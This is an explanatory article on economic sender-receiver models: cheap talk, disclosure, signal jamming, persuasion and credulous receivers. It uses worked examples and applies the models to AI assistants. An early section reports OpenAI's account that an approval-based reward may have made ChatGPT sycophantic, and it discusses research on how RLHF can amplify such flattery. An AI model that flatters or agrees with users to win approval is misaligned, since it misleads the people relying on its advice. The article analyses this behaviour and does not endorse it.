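# Do people correct for a biased sender? Rational-receiver models, human credulity and what they imply for AI influence

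## Senders, receivers and three ways to measure a receiver's error

Strategic communication is a branch of economics that studies what happens when one party knows something, another has to act on it, and the two would not choose the same action. The stock example is a used-car sale, in which the seller knows the car's condition and the buyer has to decide what to pay. Economists model such cases as sender-receiver games. The *sender*, which can be a person, a firm or an AI system, has information and chooses what to say. The *receiver* hears the sender and then judges or acts. The *state* is the fact that the sender knows and the receiver wants to know, here the condition of the car.

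The philosopher David Lewis introduced these games to explain how signals acquire meanings (Blume, Lai and Lim, *Strategic Information Transmission*, 2017). In his example, the sexton of Old North Church hangs one lantern or two to tell Paul Revere which way the British troops are coming, and both men want Revere to get it right. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in a paper with the same title, gave the sender and the receiver different interests. The size of this conflict is the sender's *bias*, the distance between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver. Many experiments use a version in which states and actions are numbers. When the state is *t*, the best action is *t* for the receiver and *t* + *b* for the sender, and each side loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it prefers. The bias is *b*, which is zero for the sexton. A car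 seller wants the highest price whatever the car is worth, so the seller's bias is largest when the car is worst.

An AI assistant can also be the sender. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound before deciding whether to invest in it. The soundness of the plan is the state, and the assistant's answer is the message. If training rewards the assistant when its user approves, the answer that earns approval may differ from the answer that would help. *Expanding on sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case involving ChatGPT. An April 2025 update added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change, combined with others, may have tipped the model towards sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.

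When the sender is software, "what the sender wants" is shorthand for what training rewards, so the vocabulary applies even if the software wants nothing. It still fits slightly imperfectly, because a car seller profits from what the buyer does, while users usually give a thumbs-up before they have done anything.

### Beliefs, equilibrium and best response

Before hearing a message, the receiver has a *prior belief*, an estimate of how likely each state is. *Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising that belief. The receiver weights each state by its prior probability and by how likely the sender would be to send this message if that state were true.

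Suppose 40 of every 100 cars on a lot are good. Every seller of a good car says "good", and so do half the sellers of bad ones. For every 100 cars, a buyer hears "good" about 40 good cars and 30 bad ones, so a car described as "good" has a 40 in 70 chance of being good, or about 57 percent. The message carries some information, since the buyer started at 40 percent. A *credulous receiver*, who takes messages at face value, would put the chance at 100 percent.

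To do this calculation, the buyer must know how often owners of bad cars say "good", which no seller will disclose. In an overview of formal models of persuasion, Little (2023) therefore counts a receiver as fully rational only if the receiver both understands the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. A strategy is a complete plan for what a sender says in each state, or for what a receiver does after each message.

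Game theory supplies the missing number by assuming *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can given the other's strategy and has correct beliefs about the other. In equilibrium, a buyer may still pay too much for a particular car, but is right about how sellers behave in general. Blume and colleagues note that the concept doesn't explain how players reach an equilibrium or establish whether they reach one at all.

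A *best response* is the action with the highest payoff given what the other side actually does, whether or not that is equilibrium behaviour. This is a less demanding standard than equilibrium play, because a buyer who has dealt with a hundred sellers and noticed how much they exaggerate can best-respond without knowing any game theory.

### Incentive, distortion and error

A sender's incentive to influence beliefs leads to receiver error only if the sender acts on it by distorting the message and the receiver fails to undo the distortion. The puzzle is how much of the incentive's effect remains after both steps.

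In a hypothetical sale, a car deserves a 6 on a nine-point quality scale, but the seller calls it an 8. The *inflation*, the amount by which the message overstates the state, is 2 points. One buyer subtracts nothing, believes 8 and is wrong by 2. Another knows that sellers exaggerate, subtracts 1, believes 7 and is wrong by 1. This is *under-correction*, an adjustment in the right direction that is too small. A third buyer subtracts 2, believes 6 and is right. The buyer's error is inflation minus correction, so it differs across the three buyers even though the seller's motive and message are the same.

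A receiver can also correct too much. If the seller had been honest and called the car a 6, a buyer who habitually subtracts 2 would have believed it was a 4 and might have walked away from a fair deal. The right amount of suspicion depends on which senders a receiver meets.

The economist Joel Sobel, as Blume and colleagues report, defines lying by the message and deception by its effect. A sender lies when he sends a message he believes is false, given its ordinary meaning. He deceives when his message leads the receiver to an action that is worse for the receiver than the action some other message would have produced. By these definitions, the seller who calls a 6 an 8 lies to all three buyers but deceives only the two who subtract too little. If all sellers added 2 and all buyers subtracted 2, "8" would in practice mean 6, and the exaggeration would mislead nobody.

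An incentive to distort also doesn't always lead to distortion. The seller wants the buyer to believe 9 but may claim only 8, because the buyer could bring a mechanic or because lying is unpleasant. Similarly, training an AI system on approval may not always make it agree more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. It derives the result that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers the model gave before this training. This condition may not hold everywhere. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the largest margins in favour of validating answers in the preference data it examined often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward for approval is therefore some reason to expect distortion,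 but only a weak guide to how much.

### What the sender may say

The rules of the exchange limit how a sender can distort. In *cheap talk*, sending a message does not itself affect the sender's payoff, and messages can be false and cannot be checked, like a seller's assurances over the telephone. In *verifiable disclosure*, the sender may reveal or withhold a fact but cannot misstate it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) gives the example of restaurants that could choose whether to post their hygiene grades. In the third setting, the sender commits in advance to a signal, which is a procedure for producing evidence, and must report whatever it produces. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor chooses the witnesses and forensic tests, but the law requires a full report to the judge.

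*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) fits all three models into one framework by varying whether information is verifiable and how far the sender is committed. Commitment is the probability that the message comes from a plan the sender announced before learning the state, rather than one the sender could privately revise afterwards. When this probability is zero, the model is cheap talk if messages can be false and disclosure if they cannot. When it is one, the sender is in the prosecutor's position.

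The receiver's task differs accordingly. A cheap-talk receiver has to discount the sender's claims, and a disclosure receiver has to infer what the sender's silence implies. A judge facing a committed prosecutor sees an honest report but has to allow for how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Even a judge who does this perfectly can be swayed in the prosecutor's favour, so a sender's influence on a decision doesn't prove that the receiver made a mistake.

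### Three yardsticks

The three buyers were easy to score because the example fixed both the car's quality and the seller's exaggeration. Real senders vary, so a researcher must choose how to measure a receiver's error. The first measure is the distance between the receiver's action and the equilibrium action, which is what the receiver would do if both sides played as theory predicts. The second is the distance from the best response to how senders actually behave. The third is the receiver's loss, in money or in accuracy.

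The three measures can rank the same people differently. Suppose that all qualities from 1 to 9 are equally common, so the average car is a 5, and that the seller's bias is so large that no claim carries information in equilibrium. A buyer who follows the equilibrium strategy ignores a claim of "8" and guesses 5. But suppose the actual sellers are more honest than in equilibrium and overstate quality by 1, 2 or 3 points equally often. A car advertised as an 8 is then equally likely to be a 7, a 6 or a 5, and the best guess is 6. Suppose also that a wrong guess costs the buyer $100 times the square of the error.

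| Buyer who hears "8" | Guess | Distance from equilibrium | Distance from best response | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the claim | 5 | 0 | 1 | $167 |
| Subtracts 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Subtracts 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | $167 |
| Subtracts nothing | 8 | 3 | 2 | $467 |

The buyer who ignores the claim plays the equilibrium strategy but loses as much money as the buyer who under-corrects by a point. The buyer who subtracts 2 is right to trust the seller more than a buyer would in equilibrium, because these sellers are more honest than equilibrium predicts. Even this buyer loses $67 on average, because the sellers are inconsistent, and no way of reading the claim "8" could remove that loss. Only the average loss above $67 comes from a buyer's own mistake.

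Laboratory experiments find something similar, usually called *overcommunication*. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006), Cai and Wang found that senders reveal more, and receivers rely on messages more, than equilibrium allows. This alone does not show that receivers were gullible, which also depends on how informative the messages were. Measuring loss can lead to yet another conclusion, since Blume and colleagues report that average payoffs in the same experiment were close to the equilibrium prediction.

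Jin and colleagues show how to measure receivers' errors against the behavior of real senders. In their disclosure game the sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reports it or says nothing, and the receiver guesses the number. In equilibrium senders withhold only a 1, so the right guess after silence is 1. If actual senders sometimes withhold a 2 or a 3, a higher guess may earn more. The researchers use the data to find how often senders reported each number, calculate the expected payoff of every possible guess, and subtract the payoff of the receiver's guess from the highest of these. By this measure receivers lost 9 to 13 percent, compared with 20 to 26 percent when the benchmark was equilibrium payoffs. The larger figure also includes losses from information that senders withheld, which receivers could not have fully recovered however well they interpreted silence.

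Each measure has a weakness. Measuring distance from equilibrium requires a single equilibrium as the benchmark, but cheap-talk games usually have several, always including one in which the receiver ignores every message. Researchers commonly use the most informative equilibrium, a choice Crawford and Sobel argued for, but a different choice would change every receiver's score.

Distance from the best response isolates the receiver's failure to correct, so it comes closest to measuring how much of a sender's incentive turns into human error. It also needs the most data, because someone has to record the true state behind each message. An experimenter who draws the states has that record, but it may never exist for an assistant's verdict on a business plan. The best response also changes when senders change their habits, so Jin and colleagues recalculated receivers' losses against only the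 most recent five rounds of play. The size of the losses barely changed.

Loss shows whether a mistake mattered, but it depends on the stakes as much as on the receiver's judgement. If each squared point cost $1 instead of $100, the credulous buyer in the table would hold the same false belief about the car but lose less than $5 on average.

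## What theory predicts when receivers are rational

A fully rational receiver's beliefs are right on average, whatever the sender wants. The sender's bias can still do damage, in a way that depends on whether the sender can say anything without penalty, can withhold evidence but not falsify it, can tamper with evidence but loses something by doing so, or can choose in advance which evidence to collect.

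### Cheap talk

In the simplest version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the state *t* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. As before, the receiver's best action is *t*, the sender's favourite is *t* + *b*, and each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they prefer. The receiver therefore does best to choose the average of all the states in which the sender would have sent the message.

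Complete honesty cannot be an equilibrium here. Suppose the bias is 1/8 and the receiver believes every number it hears. A sender who sees 0.4 wants the action 0.525, so it reports 0.525. If the receiver learns to subtract 1/8, the sender adds 2/8 instead, and so on. The sender faces no penalty for exaggerating, so these adjustments have no natural stopping point.

The two sides can settle on vaguer language. Suppose the sender says "low" when the state is below some cutoff *c* and "high" when it is above. The receiver responds to "low" with the average of the low states, *c*/2, and to "high" with the average of the high states, (1 + *c*)/2. For this to last, a sender whose state is exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred "high", so would a sender slightly below the cutoff, who would then switch. Indifference means that the sender's favourite action, *c*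 + *b*, lies midway between the receiver's two responses:

*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + 1/4

Solving for the cutoff gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With no bias, the cutoff is in the middle. At *b* = 1/8 it drops to 1/4, so "low" covers only the bottom quarter of states and "high" covers the rest. The receiver answers "low" with 1/8 and "high" with 5/8. A sender at the cutoff wants 3/8, which is equally far from both. The receiver learns a lot from "low", because a sender who wants to look good says it only when the news is bad, and rather little from "high". Once *b* reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to zero, so "low" covers no states and the messages carry no information.

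A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. In *Lecture 4*, MIT course notes on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) uses the same indifference condition to derive the general rule that each interval of states must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. At *b* = 1/20, for example, at most three intervals fit between 0 and 1, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53.

| Bias | Distinct messages, at most | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss | Sender's loss if it were honest and believed |
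|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.063 |

The receiver's loss is the uncertainty that remains after the message. The sender bears this loss too, and loses a further *b*² because the average action differs from the one it prefers. The sender is therefore worse off for being biased. It would do better in every row if it could commit to telling the truth, but the receiver has no reason to believe a promise that the sender will want to break.

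Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this interval form under much weaker assumptions than equally likely states and squared losses. Part of the reasoning is that, for any two actions the receiver might take, there is a state at which the sender is indifferent between them. The receiver's ideal action in that state and the sender's higher ideal must both lie between the two actions, so the actions are at least *b* apart and only a limited number can fit. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

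The equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, known as "babbling", exists at every level of bias. Wolitzky describes a test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) that often rules it out. They ask whether a sender in the worst possible state would want to prove that the state is that bad. At *b* = 1/8, that sender wants the action 1/8. Babbling produces 1/2, while a believable confession would produce 0, which is closer to 1/8. Such a confession seems credible from a sender who wants to look good, so babbling is suspect. The two-message equilibrium passes the test because it already gives that sender exactly 1/8.

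The limit of 1/4 also depends on the setup. If states come in steps, the sender cannot exaggerate by just a little. With four equally spaced states of 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, a sender with a bias below 1/8 prefers the truth to overstating by a full step, so complete honesty is an equilibrium after all. At a bias of 3/16 it is not, because a sender in state 0 would rather have the receiver believe the state is 1/4. This matters for experiments because they usually use whole numbers.

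A sender who wants the same thing in every state can sometimes still be informative if there is more than one thing to talk about. Wolitzky presents an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller earns the same from selling either of two goods, and the buyer can buy at most one. The value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of keeping the money. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects that good to be worth 2/3 and buys two thirds of the time. The seller has no reason to lie about the ranking, though it would lie about whether either good is worth buying. Wolitzky cautions that this honesty may be fragile. If the seller earned slightly more from one good, it could recommend that good even when the other was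 better.

### Unraveling

A receiver learns much more from a biased sender when the sender cannot lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument for this in 1981, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits them with starting the literature on verifiable disclosure.

In a disclosure game like that of Jin and colleagues, there are five equally likely states, numbered 1 to 5, and the sender wants the receiver to guess as high as possible. If all senders stayed silent, the receiver's best guess would be the average, 3. But senders with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by disclosing their number, which would lower the average among those who stayed silent.

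| Numbers of the senders still silent | Right guess after silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

The rows are steps in an argument rather than rounds of play. A sender with a 2 who understands the argument discloses immediately, and a receiver who understands it guesses 1 if the sender stays silent. A sender with a 1 has no reason to prefer disclosure or silence, because the receiver will guess 1 either way. The receiver therefore makes no mistakes, even though the sender is as biased as possible.

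The result needs quite a few things to be true at once:

- The sender knows the state, and the receiver knows that it does.
- The sender can prove the state at no cost.
- The sender cannot misstate it. In business, a VoxEU column on restaurant hygiene grades points out, this is the job of certification agencies and truth-in-advertising laws.
- Every sender wants a higher guess, and the receiver knows this. If some senders wanted to look bad, silence could hide a 5.
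- The receiver draws the right conclusion from silence, and senders expect it to.

A credulous receiver violates the last condition. The other conditions can fail even when everyone is rational, and then some senders stay silent although receivers interpret their silence correctly.

Suppose that each point of the receiver's guess is worth $100 to the sender and that proving the number costs $120. In one equilibrium, senders with a 1, 2 or 3 say nothing and the receiver guesses 2. A sender with a 3 would collect $300 by disclosing but keep only $180 after paying for proof, less than the $200 it gets by staying silent. A sender with a 4 discloses because it keeps $280. The receiver overestimates the 1 and underestimates the 3, but its guess of 2 is correct on average, and it can't do better without more information.

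Doubt about whether the sender knows anything has a similar effect, an idea that goes back to Ronald Dye (1985). Suppose there are ten senders. Five have no information and cannot prove it. The other five know their states, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Those with a 3, 4 or 5 disclose, while those with a 1 or 2 stay silent, as do the five uninformed senders, whose states average 3. The right guess after silence is (5 × 3 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.6. By staying silent, the sender with a 1 gains roughly 1.6 points and the sender with a 2 gains about 0.6. The receiver's guesses are still right on average, so these gains are offset by losses to the uninformed senders, whom the receiver underrates by about 0.4 each on average.

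Economists have often treated these as separate explanations. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine them in *Random Disclosure Costs* by supposing that each sender faces a disclosure cost that only it knows. Their model reduces to the $120 example if the cost is the same for everyone, and to Dye's model if the cost is zero for some senders and infinite for others. In either case, a rational receiver values silence at the average state among senders for whom disclosing isn't worthwhile.

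Bertomeu and colleagues also argue that disclosure can unravel completely even when it is costly, contrary to the common belief that costs always lead some senders to withhold. This can happen when disastrous states are frequent enough that receivers would think very poorly of a silent firm, so every firm pays to disclose. The same cost can also allow several equilibria. In the example above, a cost of $120 is equally compatible with an equilibrium where only senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and the receiver guesses 1.5. Bertomeu and colleagues select the equilibrium in which the receiver interprets silence most favourably, arguing that a silent sender could credibly propose that interpretation.

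Their model has some empirical support. If every firm faced the same fixed cost of disclosure, only those with sufficiently good news would disclose. But a substantial share of the company earnings forecasts that Bertomeu and colleagues examined were bad news, which makes more sense if costs vary from firm to firm. Whether or not costs vary, a company's silence is poor evidence that its customers or investors are naive unless a researcher has ruled out disclosure costs and doubt about what the company knows.

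### Signal jamming

In many situations the receiver sees a measurement that the sender can influence, such as a worker's output or a company's profits, rather than a claim or a proof. The receiver observes the state plus whatever the sender has added. Economists call adding to the measurement in this way *signal jamming*.

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) models a manager whose talent nobody knows, not even the manager. Output in each period is talent plus effort plus luck. Employers see only the total, which they use to estimate talent and set the next wage. The manager therefore has a reason to work harder than the current wage alone would justify, hoping employers will mistake effort for talent.

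A two-year example shows why this hope fails and why the manager works anyway. Employers initially expect the manager's talent to be worth $100,000 a year. When they revise that estimate, they give it and last year's performance equal weight. Effort that adds *x* thousand dollars to output is as unpleasant for the manager as losing *x*²/20 thousand dollars. In the second year the manager has no future wage to influence, so the manager makes no extra effort and earns the employers' estimate of talent.

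In equilibrium the manager adds $5,000 of output in the first year. Employers expect this and subtract $5,000 from what they see, so their estimate of talent is unbiased and the manager gains nothing from trying to impress them. If the manager stopped, average output would fall to $100,000, but employers would still subtract $5,000, and their estimate of talent would drop to halfway between $100,000 and $95,000. The next year's wage would be $2,500 lower, while the saved effort would be worth only $1,250. Adding $10,000 instead of $5,000 would also leave the manager worse off, because it would raise the wage by $2,500 but take extra effort worth $3,750.

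Holmstrom compares the manager's position to a rat race. The market's expectation is correct, and it keeps the manager working. Unlike in cheap talk, the escalation stops, because each additional dollar of distortion costs more than the last but has the same effect on beliefs.

The incentive is stronger when employers have more to learn. If talent is fixed, they know it almost perfectly after many years, so a good year barely changes their estimate and effort to impress them falls toward zero. If talent keeps changing, the incentive persists. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects several of Holmstrom's formulas without changing the qualitative results. In the long run, the manager adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals β(1 − μ)/(1 − βμ), where β is the value today of a dollar next year and μ is the weight employers leave on their old estimate.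 A sender therefore has less reason to tamper with a measurement when the receiver gives it less weight. With β at 0.9, the expression is 0.82 if employers give new results half the weight and 0.47 if they give them a tenth.

The manager's effort does produce something of value. In the two-year example, the efficient amount of extra output is $10,000, since up to that point each extra dollar of output is worth more than the effort it takes. The wish to impress employers leads the manager to add $5,000, half the efficient amount. Holmstrom contrasts this with a pure signalling model of schooling, in which students work hard for grades even though the work produces nothing of value.

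Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied the idea to a case where the distortion is plainly harmful. Managers can raise this year's earnings by sacrificing larger earnings next year, for instance by cutting back on client service. Investors cannot see the sacrifice directly. They use current earnings to forecast future ones, so a manager who cares about today's share price has a reason to make it. In Stein's model, the manager goes on borrowing from the future until the next dollar of current earnings costs

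(1 + *r*)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/*r*)

dollars next year. Here *r* is the discount rate, π is the fraction of the manager's shares that will be sold at the current price, and α is the weight that investors give to the latest earnings. If π is zero, the expression is just 1 + *r*, and the manager borrows nothing. For illustration, set *r* to 10 percent, π to 10 percent and α to 0.2. The manager will then give up as much as $1.47 next year to show one more dollar today, when anything above $1.10 makes the company less valuable.

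Investors in the model know how much managers borrow each year and how much they repay, so they work out what earnings would have been without the manipulation. The shares trade at the right price for a company run this way, but the company is worth less because each year's repayment exceeds the new borrowing. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't borrow and investors made no adjustment, but managers could easily fool investors who made no adjustment, so they would start borrowing again.

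Stein was answering economists, among them Michael Jensen, who had argued that managers have no reason to inflate earnings in a market that cannot be systematically fooled. The mistake in this argument is to infer that senders behave well because receivers hold accurate beliefs. Jensen had also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which seemed to show that the market doesn't punish long-term thinking. Stein replied that prices should rise even more if managers are too short-sighted. If a manager accepts only projects that return 47 percent, investors can infer from an announcement that the project is very profitable.

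Investors in Stein's model can undo the manipulation because every manager has the same incentive. If half the managers instead added 2 points to a measure and half added nothing, and investors couldn't tell them apart, investors would deduct the average of 1 point from everyone, overrating the first group and underrating the second. Differences between managers can also make the distortion informative. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models managers who privately know whether a fall in their firm's value is temporary. Those who know it is temporary cut investment to boost earnings and show investors that the firm is strong, although some of the strongest firms don't need to.

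### Bayesian persuasion

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor and a judge both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants the correct verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless, and chooses the investigation but must report its full result.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30 percent who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a deliberately imprecise test, which returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

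Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The test reports "guilty" for all 30 of the guilty and for 30 of the innocent. A judge who sees this report knows that the chance of guilt is one half, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants, so the judge convicts. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

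The judge's average belief is still 0.3. In 60 cases the judge thinks the chance of guilt is 0.5, and in 40 cases zero, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If the judge's beliefs are correct, multiplying the number of defendants who receive a given report by the judge's belief after that report gives the number of guilty people among them. Adding these numbers up over all reports gives the total number of guilty people, which no test can change. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender faces no other constraint and can produce any pattern of beliefs that averages out to the prior by choosing a suitable test.

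The prosecutor benefits because the judge convicts once the believed probability of guilt reaches one half. Raising that probability from 0.3 to 0.5 turns an acquittal into a conviction, while lowering it from 0.3 to zero changes nothing, because the judge was going to acquit anyway. The prosecutor's best test therefore leaves the judge either certain of innocence or exactly half convinced of guilt, which is enough to convict. If a "guilty" report left the judge more than half convinced, the prosecutor could have the test report a few more innocent people as guilty and still get convictions.

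This trick may not work where a receiver's action changes smoothly with its belief. If a buyer's offer rises by $100 for each ten-point increase in the chance that a car is good, a seller who wants only a high offer cannot raise the average offer with any test, because the higher offers after good reports are offset by the lower offers after bad ones.

These predictions also depend on the sender's commitment to report whatever the test produces. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who must publish one test but can secretly run others and publish only the results it likes. Their motivating example is drug companies, which must report pre-registered trials but can delay or conceal the results of later ones. They cite DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), who found that only about 41 percent of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018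 and 2019 met the one-year reporting deadline.

In one of their examples, the sender gets 0, 2 or 3 depending on the receiver's action. The receiver chooses the action that gives the sender 2 once the receiver's belief that the state is good reaches one third, and the action that gives the sender 3 once it reaches two thirds. If the published test brings this belief to exactly one third, the sender could then run a conclusive test in secret and reveal the result only if it is good. A rational receiver who suspects this treats the absence of a second result as bad news, even if there was no second test. The receiver's belief then falls below one third, and the sender gets 0.

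Dai and colleagues show that this problem arises only if the receiver is unsure how many extra tests the sender can run. If both sides know the limit is two, the sender can run two uninformative tests and publish them, which proves it has hidden nothing. The problem also doesn't affect the original prosecutor. After a "guilty" report the judge already convicts, and after an "innocent" report no further evidence can help, so the prosecutor has nothing to gain from a secret test.

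### What rationality protects

The judge's average belief stays at 0.3 for a reason that applies to any receiver who understands the sender's strategy. After each message, or after silence, the receiver's estimate is the average state among the senders who behave that way. Averaged over all senders, these estimates must equal the average state. So a sender may have a strong incentive to shift beliefs, and may act on it, without changing the average belief.

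This leaves plenty of room for wrong decisions. Suppose the prosecutor knows whether each defendant is guilty and faces the same judge under different rules:

| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions per 100 defendants | Wrong verdicts per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Assert guilt without proof | 0 | 30 guilty people acquitted |
| Reveal or withhold conclusive evidence, at no cost | 30 | 0 |
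| Commit to a test and report the result in full | 60 | 30 innocent people convicted |

In the top row, the judge ignores the prosecutor, who would say "guilty" about any defendant. In the middle row, disclosure unravels, and the judge treats missing evidence as proof of innocence. The bottom row has as many wrong verdicts as the top row, but the errors are convicted innocents instead of freed criminals, so the prosecutor's test is worth nothing to the judge. The prosecutor's motives and the judge's intelligence are the same in all three rows, and only the rules of communication differ.

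The judge's beliefs are also wrong in a predictable direction for particular people. The average belief in guilt is about 0.21 for innocent defendants, when it should be 0, and 0.5 for guilty ones, when it should be 1. These errors cancel out over all 100 defendants. Receivers make the same kind of error about a sender who has no information but whom they suspect of hiding something.

A rational receiver can also ignore the sender, so on average a message cannot make the receiver's decisions worse than they would have been without one. On average, the judge in the bottom row does no better with the message than without it. But this guarantee covers only how well the receiver decides given the facts, and a sender who jams a signal may change the facts. In Stein's model, investors price the company correctly, but the company they own has turned down good investments.

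All of these results assume that the receiver knows how senders behave. If managers in the two-year example add $5,000 to output and employers deduct only $3,000, the adjusted output is $2,000 too high on average. Employers give it half the weight, so they overestimate talent by $1,000 on average. This bias favours the sender, and averaging over more managers doesn't remove it.

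## What theory predicts when some receivers are credulous

Employers who deduct $3,000 for a $5,000 distortion are neither rational nor completely credulous. To model this kind of partial correction, some economists add a few credulous people to a rational audience, while others assume that everyone makes the same partial mistake. The models make different predictions about who ends up with false beliefs, how senders respond and, in some cases, the direction of the error.

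### A market with some credulous investors

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) modifies Crawford and Sobel's game by assuming that a fraction α of receivers believe whatever they hear. The other receivers are sophisticated, meaning they know the sender's strategy and interpret the message accordingly. The main application is a stock analyst who addresses a whole market and cares about the average response.

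Suppose a share is worth *t* dollars and the analyst wants investors, on average, to value it at *t* + *b*. Sophisticated investors work out that it is worth *t*, while credulous investors believe the analyst's message *m*. The analyst gets exactly the response it wants if

(1 − α) × *t* + α × *m* = *t* + *b*

and therefore *m* = *t* + *b*/α. Inflation is *b*/α.

If *b* is $5 and a quarter of investors are credulous, the analyst adds $20, reporting that a $100 share is worth $120. Three quarters of investors subtract the $20 and value the share correctly, the rest believe $120, and the average valuation is $105. The exaggeration has a natural stopping point here, unlike in ordinary cheap talk. If the analyst said $121, every investor's valuation would rise by a dollar and the average would be $106, which is more than the analyst wants.

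| Credulous investors | Inflation, and error of each credulous investor | Average error of all investors | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 | $5 | 25 |
| 50% | $10 | $5 | 50 |
| 25% | $20 | $5 | 100 |
| 10% | $50 | $5 | 250 |

The average error equals the analyst's bias, however small the share of credulous investors. As that share falls, the same total error is spread over fewer people, so the average squared error, *b*²/α, rises. Sophisticated investors lose nothing in any row.

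Some people know that analysts exaggerate but don't know by how much. Kartik and colleagues allow for this by letting the credulous group follow a rule of thumb, and their general solution implies that the rule doesn't help. If the credulous investors, a quarter of the market, always subtract $8, the analyst adds $28 instead of $20, and the investors still end up believing $120. The discount would protect them only if the analyst didn't expect it.

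The formula gives strange answers when credulous investors are very rare. If they make up 1 percent of the market, the analyst has to say a $100 share is worth $600, and people who would believe $120 might well doubt $600. Kartik and colleagues note that a limit on what credulous receivers will believe has the same effect as an upper limit on the state, which changes the result.

### A single client who may be credulous

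An adviser who talks to one client has no average response to aim at. The adviser does not know whether the client is credulous, only that the probability is α. Kartik and colleagues find that inflation is again *b*/α.

With the same numbers, a sophisticated client values the share at $100, $5 below what the adviser wants, and a credulous client values it at $120, $15 above. Raising the message by a dollar would have a three-quarters chance of narrowing the $5 gap and a one-quarter chance of widening the $15 gap. Because losses are squared, the adviser weighs each gap by its size as well as its probability. The two results are equal (¾ × 5 = ¼ × 15), so the adviser gains nothing by changing the message.

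The expected valuation is still $105, but the adviser's average squared loss is *b*²(1/α − 1), or 75, while the analyst's is zero. If the adviser were honest and every client believed it, its loss would be only 25.

For a single client, constant inflation also requires a state with no lower limit, but a share price cannot fall below zero. When there is a lowest state, Kartik and colleagues select the equilibrium in which the sender in that state adds only *b*. Inflation then rises towards *b*/α as the state improves. With the numbers above, their equation implies that the adviser adds $5 to a worthless share, about $17.60 to a $15 share and about $19.20 to a $30 share. The analyst who addresses a market adds the full $20 even to a worthless share.

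### When the scale has a top

On a scale that stops at 100, a sender can exaggerate a 99 only slightly. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, study a single receiver when all states from 0 to some maximum are equally likely and a credulous receiver never believes anything above the maximum. They find an equilibrium in which the sender adds *b*/α in low states, as before, but in high states sends reports that cluster near the top of the scale.

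Suppose the maximum is 100, the bias is 5 and the receiver is credulous half the time. Their formulas give a cutoff of 88. Below 88, the sender adds 10 to the true state, so a sophisticated receiver can work out the state exactly. Above 88, the sender says "100", and a sophisticated receiver guesses 94.

A sender whose state is exactly 88 wants the action 93 and is indifferent between the two kinds of message. If it says "98", the receiver chooses 98 or 88, both of which are 5 away from 93. If it says "100", the receiver chooses 100 or 94, which are 7 and 1 away. The average squared loss is 25 in both cases.

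Credulous receivers overestimate the state by 10 when it is below the cutoff, but by only 6 on average when it is above, because senders cannot report more than 100. Over all states and both kinds of receiver, the average error is about 4.8, slightly less than the bias of 5.

When the probability of credulity, α, is lower, the sender has to inflate more and so reaches the ceiling in a lower state. When α is below a quarter, the crowded region at the top also splits into two or more intervals, each with its own message. The equilibrium exists only if the bias is small enough compared with α and the length of the scale. At a minimum, *b*/α has to fit on the scale, because otherwise even the sender in the lowest state couldn't exaggerate by that much.

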